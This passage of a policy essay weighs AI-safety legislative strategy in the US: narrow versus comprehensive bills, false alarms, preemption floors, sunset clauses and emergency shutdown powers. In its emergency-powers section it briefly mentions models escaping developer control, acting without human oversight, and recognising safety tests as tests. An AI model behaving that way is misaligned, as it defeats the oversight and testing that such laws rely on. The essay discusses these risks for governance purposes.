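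An AI advocate might accept the same bargain if one law were enough, but frontier AI law will probably need frequent amendment, so advocates will have to ask Congress for help again. A government department keeps its staff and its access to Congress even after members stop trusting it, whereas a small advocacy group may have little to offer once people doubt its word.

### Accusations of fear-mongering about AI

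In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Anthropic responded that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, put its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

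A month later, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. In response, Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for making AI regulation a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought companies were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

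LeCun's concern was reasonable, since Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rules and outsiders could check little of its account. But the company's keeping quiet about the attack would have been worse. A government office that investigated such incidents would give legislators a source with no commercial interest in the rules. Such an office would not have satisfied everyone in September 2026, when Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

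These critics accused people of exaggerating a danger, but opponents of gun control sometimes go further and accuse its advocates of welcoming the harm. Bearing Arms' *Support for Gun Control Ticks Upward in Aftermath of Apalachee High Shooting* (2024) suggests that gun-control advocates, perhaps unconsciously, "like mass shootings" because their movement gains from them. But gaining support after a shooting doesn't mean that advocates welcome it. IVN's *Politicizing the Tragedy* (2015) argues that people who say "don't politicize the tragedy" usually object only to politics they disagree with.

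AI safety advocates are more exposed to this charge if they say publicly that they need a disaster. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, complains that people on the same side often say they just have to hope for warning shots. Elmore refuses to ever hope for them, because the movement exists to prevent disasters, and thinks that looking for the bright side of failure is callous and distracting.

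Advocates can reply that they are hoping for a window of opportunity, whatever opens it. This distinction matters if an election or a persuasive test result would suit them just as well, but much less if their plan depends on people getting hurt. Such a plan also gives them a reason to oppose a narrow law that might prevent the disaster, and critics would be right to point that out.

### How people judge demands made after a tragedy

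There is little direct evidence on whether people trust advocates less for making demands after a tragedy. Hai and Perlman (2022), in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults about a politician who linked wildfires to climate change. Republicans thought the politician less capable of dealing with weather disasters when the politician made this link, and they became less supportive of protection against similar disasters. So blaming a disaster on a disputed cause can reduce both trust in the speaker and support for the remedy, at least among people inclined to dispute that cause.

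In a study of 3,000 adults, Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry found that a Republican politician's response to a fictional mass shooting did not change support for six gun policies (Dolan, 2026, *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion*). Some participants read about the shooting and a response in which the politician offered condolences, blamed mental illness and criminals, or supported "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. But the researchers did not ask whether participants trusted the politician, and many Americans already had settled views on guns.

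Neither experiment compared a bill published before a disaster with one written afterwards, though that comparison would be the most useful test for advocates who hold a bill in reserve. Polls show that support for gun control often rises after a mass shooting, so any distaste for people who make demands then does not seem to outweigh sympathy for the cause. But legislators who deal with advocates for years may remember their behaviour longer than the public does.

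### The cost of false alarms

The plan for a "February 2020" moment warns that if a group declares a crisis that turns out not to be one, it will also hurt everyone else's standing. But the plan advises groups not to worry about this too much, because fear of embarrassment is likely to make most of them act too late.

Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of the danger. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

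However, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, describe earlier research on how people respond to inaccurate warnings as "incomplete and inconclusive". *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that some studies of collision warnings in cars found that drivers obeyed unreliable systems less, while others found no difference.

Avoiding false alarms can also mean missing real dangers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that between 2011 and 2015, the share of American tornado warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%.

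If a timely alarm about AI does four times as much good as a false one does harm, raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis is above 20%. Alarms raised at 20% would be wrong four times out of five, so an organisation could make sensible decisions and still acquire a bad record. Stating the probability each time would help, because people could compare it with how often crises followed.

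People usually know within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but they may not know for years whether advocates' warnings about AI were. Critics can call those warnings false at any time, and precautions that work can make the warnings look unnecessary.

### Supporting weak rules and opposing real ones

Supporting narrow laws can also confuse people about what an advocate wants. A legislator who has heard a group call for a worldwide halt to AI development may wonder why it now supports a modest transparency rule. Some supporters of a ban expect most people to understand that weak rules can be better than none, but admit they may lose a few. An advocate can limit the confusion by endorsing the rule and saying in the same statement what it would leave undone. Staying silent can do harm too. Green-Lowe thought Congress took the risk less seriously because the DNA-screening bill lacked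 endorsements.

People who call for regulation but oppose each bill that might pass have a worse problem. Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful AI models. A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for federal law. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's request, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing.

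Safety advocates who hold out for a comprehensive bill can also seem to be waiting for a disaster. They can counter that impression by saying in advance which terms a bill needs to win their support, and then supporting a bill that contains them. Maria Cantwell's September 2026 demand for independent testing was specific enough for others to tell whether a later bill met it.

### Making a prepared bill easier to trust

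Advocates can reduce suspicion by publishing their bill before any disaster and asking Congress to pass it in quiet times. The Center for AI Policy did both, so it could truthfully say it had never wanted Congress to wait. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) quotes similar advice from a researcher, who thinks gun-control advocates should try to change public opinion over many years and pass laws in friendlier states, instead of hoping tragedies will change minds quickly.

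Publishing a bill early is only a partial defence. Government officials had publicly argued for many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions before the September 11 attacks, so critics knew the provisions were old. An early text proves that its supporters believed in it before the disaster, but they still have to show that it would help prevent another one.

If advocates keep a bill's text unchanged after a disaster, everyone can see that nobody has slipped in extra powers. They should change it if the event reveals something they had missed, and explain each change. For example, Congress added a requirement for evidence of safety to the stalled drug bill after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. An AI accident could be equally informative if investigators studied it as closely as they study plane crashes.

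Advocates could also publish a list of the provisions that would have helped in the actual disaster and move the rest to a separate bill. Feingold supported many parts of the PATRIOT Act and might have voted for a smaller version. But the provisions moved to a separate bill may not pass. If Kefauver had kept only the parts of the 1962 drug law that thalidomide justified, Congress might not have passed the effectiveness requirement for years.

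## Comparing the choices with numbers, and the clauses that change the result

An advocate who is offered a weak bill has to compare it with a better one that may never come. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, suggests an informal test, under which an advocate should reject a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to believe that Congress will offer it. Salib was replying to writers who agreed that AI could cause mass-casualty disasters but opposed California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. They complained of vague terms, underfunded state agencies, and costs that would fall hardest on small firms. Salib answered that almost any law has these faults.

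Salib thought the critics had no such reason, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and the average AI bill was worse than the two the critics disliked. He thought that if states later passed a patchwork of bad laws, Congress could override them. The prediction has held so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a year later Congress still has not passed a statute on frontier AI.

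People who want a stricter law can use the same test. They can now describe a better bill without much trouble, but they have less reason to expect it to pass. On 19 November 2026, House Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still collecting advice on the text, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

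Salib's test doesn't specify how strong the reason has to be or account for the possibility that passing the weak bill changes the chance of getting the better one. A short formula can do both.

### The value of enacting and of holding

Let N be the value of the narrow law and C the value of the comprehensive one, both measured as improvements on current law. A usable window opens with probability w. During that window, the comprehensive bill passes with probability c₁ if the narrow law is already in force and c₀ if it isn't. A comprehensive law would replace the narrow one, so if both pass, the total value is C, not C + N.

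Enacting the narrow law now is worth

w c₁ C + (1 − w c₁) N

and holding is worth

w c₀ C

Suppose, for illustration, that N = 10, C = 100, c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = 0.3. The narrow law then does a tenth as much good as the comprehensive one and lowers the comprehensive law's chance of passing from 50% to 30%.

| Chance of a usable window (w) | Enacting now | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 18.1 | 15 |
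| 0.43 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 0.6 | 26.2 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 45 |

In general, the two choices are equal when

w = N / (c₀C − c₁(C − N))

If the narrow law leaves the later chance unchanged or raises it (c₁ ≥ c₀), enacting it is better at every w, because the advocate gets the narrow law and gives up nothing. In this example, even if a window is certain to open, holding is better only if the narrow law lowers the later chance below about 0.44. Someone arguing from lock-in therefore has to show that the effect is fairly large, not just that it exists.

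The next table gives the value of w above which holding wins, with C and c₀ as before.

| | c₁ = 0.1 | c₁ = 0.3 | c₁ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| N = 10 | 24% | 43% | never |
| N = 30 | 70% | never | never |

The top row applies to people who think disclosure rules do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. For them, even a small chance of a window seems to justify holding. But N and c₁ are probably connected, because a law that hardly improves on current policy also does little to satisfy the senator whose vote decides the next bill. An advocate who combines a tiny N with a c₁ of 0.1 has to believe that the law would reassure people far more than it protected them, or that it would come with a federal ceiling.

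The earlier arrival-rate example gave about a 9% chance over four years. That figure already included Congress choosing the advocate's bill, so it corresponds to w × c₀ and makes holding worth about 9. The narrow law alone is worth 10, so enacting it is better even if it makes the comprehensive bill impossible. The well-prepared advocate in the same example had a 27% chance, which makes holding worth 27. Enacting would be worth about 25 if the narrow law again cut the chance by two-fifths. These values are close enough that a small change in any of the guesses could reverse the result.

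### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out harm that occurs before the window opens. Suppose each law's benefits are spread evenly over ten years and the window opens after four. The comprehensive law then yields 60 instead of 100, and a narrow law passed now yields 4 before the comprehensive one replaces it. At w = 0.6, enacting is worth 19.7 and holding 18, so enacting becomes the better choice. Delay loses less than this if most of the danger comes late, when models are more capable. If the shock that opens the window is an irreversible catastrophe, no law passed afterwards is worth much, so the advocate should leave such shocks out of w.

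Pushing a narrow bill also takes effort, and the bill may fail. If it passes with probability p, and failure changes nothing else, trying is worth p times the gap between enacting and holding. At w = 0.3 the gap is 3.1, so trying to pass a bill with a 20% chance is worth about 0.6. An advocate who could do more good than that with the same months of work should do that other work instead, even while hoping that the narrow bill passes.

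The narrow law may change w. At w = 0.6, holding is worth 30. If incident reports made it easier to recognise AI as the cause of a disaster, and so raised w to 0.75, enacting would be worth slightly more than 30. The law could instead lower w by preventing the disaster that would have opened the window. The formula can then mislead, because a lower w counts against the law. The harm the law prevents belongs in N, which may then be very large.

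An advocate has little control over w, but the wording of a bill directly affects N and c₁, and some clauses can create a new window without a disaster.

### A floor in place of a ceiling

A federal ceiling lowers N by the value of the state laws it displaces. If the narrow law is worth 10 and those state laws would have been worth 6, N falls to 4, and holding becomes the better choice once w passes 19%, instead of 43%. If the state laws would have been worth more than 10, the narrow law is a net loss even without counting lock-in.

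The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling on state regulation by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases. By November the sponsors were planning a floor instead, meaning a federal minimum that states could exceed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes this and other changes, such as penalties for near misses.

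On 18 November, California published recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's training and use, authority to order an immediate shutdown, and power to limit AI systems that improve themselves. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The July ceiling would probably have blocked the testing requirement, but the shutdown power might have survived because the clause covered only transparency, audits and incident reports.

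In a September letter to Senate leaders, Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal floor and objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts preemption only if Congress first enacts a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and only for the safety functions that the law covers. This condition is useful because it specifies what Congress would have to enact in exchange for preemption, although Anthropic has an interest in where the standard is set because it wrote the proposal used for comparison.

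A floor can fail because it loses Republican votes. Maloy supports leaving room for Utah's own safeguards, but that is only one vote. Even so, a floor that is unlikely to pass is better in the example than a ceiling that is sure to pass. At w = 0.3, a law with the ceiling just described is worth 12.6, less than the 15 that holding is worth.

Courts can also weaken a floor. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, even though the federal car-safety law expressly preserved ordinary lawsuits. The court found that the claim conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate decision to give manufacturers a choice of restraints. An AI developer could similarly argue that a strict state rule obstructs a federal decision to leave some choice to companies. Drafters can reduce this risk by declaring that the federal duties are minimums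 and that stricter state rules don't conflict with them.

### Sunset clauses and what happens when they run out

Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses because they reverse the burden of proof. A rule that expires by default survives only if someone shows that it works. In practice, whether a rule is renewed depends a lot on who wants to keep it.

| Provision | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
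| Independent counsel law, 1978 | 5 years | Renewed twice, lapsed in 1992, revived in 1994, lapsed for good in 1999 |
| Federal assault weapons ban, 1994 | 10 years | Expired in 2004 |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | 3 years | Extended repeatedly, then made permanent in 2016 |
| PATRIOT Act's temporary surveillance powers, 2001 | About 4 years | Most made permanent in 2006; the last lapsed in 2020 |
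| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 | About 3 years | Extended in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't estimate a renewal rate from them. Texas has reviewed its state agencies under a sunset law since the late 1970s and has kept roughly four out of five. Renewal seems to be the usual result, but it isn't automatic.

Organised beneficiaries probably explain much of the pattern. Insurers and property owners wanted the terrorism programme, and internet companies wanted the tax ban. The assault weapons ban polled well, but its opponents were better organised, and in 2004 they only had to prevent a vote. The independent counsel law had few supporters left by 1999, after investigations had damaged presidents of both parties.

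The Internet Tax Freedom Act is the closest precedent for the AI bargain, because it initially barred state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Congress attached some of the extensions to spending bills and the permanent ban to a trade bill, so members never had to defend it at length. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Great American AI Act's three-year limit on preemption would have forced Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law changed. But AI companies would have had good reason to seek a quiet extension. The July FRONTIER Act displaced fewer state laws, but perhaps for longer, because its summary gives no end date for its ceiling.

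An expiry date on preemption can still help safety advocates. It creates a policy window on a known date, when the industry needs Congress to extend preemption and advocates can ask for stronger duties in return. Suppose a crisis has a 0.3 chance of opening a usable window and the deadline adds a separate 0.3 chance. The chance of at least one window is then 0.51, and enacting is worth 23.8 instead of 18.1. Holding creates no deadline, so its value stays at 15. Most of the gain from enacting with an expiry date disappears if leaders can put an extension without new duties into a must-pass bill.

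An expiry date on the safety duties is a larger gamble. In the status quo model, expiry returns current law to zero and restores the room for change that an early law had used up. Whoever controls the agenda that year can use that room to pass a stronger law, or let the duties lapse without a vote. The companies under the duties are organised and most people who benefit are not, so safety advocates should usually want the ceiling to expire and the duties to stay. Someone who mainly fears bad regulation should want the opposite.

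Dickinson and Frazier want a "sunrise clause", which would delay the law until an agency has enough expertise. This prevents a period in which companies file documents that nobody can assess, but it also lets a hostile administration keep the law from taking effect by not hiring anyone. A fixed start date, with an earlier start if the agency is ready, would prevent that.

### Reviews that Congress can't easily ignore

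Congress can order a review of a law instead of ending it. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. The official could have tightened them without another vote in Congress, which would have made lock-in less of a worry.

The same bill had a weaker review for its definition of a frontier model, which it set at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The under secretary would have reconsidered that threshold every two years but could only have raised it, which would exempt more models. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the threshold might have needed to be lowered instead. Anthropic's proposal starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

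Some reviews are meant to prepare for a later law. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would require a plan for permanent oversight based on the Energy Department's test results. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would probably raise c₁ by giving supporters of a comprehensive bill an official draft backed by test results, though Congress would not have to vote on it.

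Congress often ignores such duties even when it has set them for itself. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending any emergency a president has declared. For decades Congress rarely did, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed review becomes "mere bureaucratic pageantry". They want the statute to name the reviewer, the measures of success and the findings that would lead to revision or repeal.

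A rule that takes effect unless Congress objects is harder to ignore. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could complain about losing a local base but couldn't take it off the list, and the Pentagon closed hundreds of sites. A similar clause could let an expert panel's testing standards take effect after 60 days unless Congress voted them down.

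That device can fail too, because a default rule gives opponents a strong reason to prevent the first report. In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose proposals to limit Medicare spending would have taken effect by default. No president ever seated a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018.

### Emergency powers enacted in advance

Congress can also pass a law now that gives officials a power they may use only if a specified danger appears. Winter and Bullock recommend something close to this. Such a power costs companies little until the danger arrives, so a senator who thinks AI will never threaten anyone has less reason to oppose it. It also avoids the main weakness of holding bills for a crisis, since officials don't have to wait for Congress to act during an emergency.

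Suppose an emergency power would be worth 40 if officials used it in time, the danger has a 50% chance of appearing, and officials would then have a 40% chance of acting in time. The power adds 8 to the value of the narrow law, raising N from 10 to 18. Holding the comprehensive bill is then the better choice only if w exceeds 71%. Even if the power reassured people and c₁ fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold would still be 54%, above the original 43%.

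The July FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed proposal. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would let the commerce secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to contribute in a particular way, such as by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

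The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which would end after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day.

A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have to build in a way to shut a model down. They would pay up to $2 million a day for failing to do so and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents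 the bill covers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

Bureau of AI, a trade site for risk managers, objects that phrases like this are matters of judgement and don't specify what evidence is enough. Officials would have to settle that during the emergency, while the company disputed it. One remedy is to specify in advance which test results would be enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which a developer commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses a stated level of dangerous capability. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice define at least one level that no current model has reached and estimate when they will pass it. A statute could attach legal consequences to such levels, but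 those consequences would still depend on tests that a model might recognise as tests and on thresholds that companies would lobby to set high.

Someone also has to notice the danger and report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such an assessor. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would mostly report on itself. An order would also achieve little once thieves or the public had copied the model's files.

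Officials who already have the power to act may hesitate to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration could already ground an aircraft when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on one. A second crash followed on 10 March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The agency grounded the planes on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so. Its existing power let it issue a nationwide order within three days, faster than any new law could have, but didn't prevent the second crash.

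Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could order federal restrictions on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised decisions such as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, which Roll Call reports the government lifted later that month. But if the secretary served a president who thought the danger was a hoax and didn't act, no other federal official could. Drafters could require the secretary to answer an assessor's referral in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress, so that a refusal to act would at least be recorded as the secretary's decision.

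Officials could also overuse these orders, since the same official who issues an order would make the new finding that renews it. The yearly renewals of the Iran emergency suggest that this can become routine. The hearing and the court review protect against overuse better than the 90-day limit does, provided judges can see enough of the evidence to disagree with the official.
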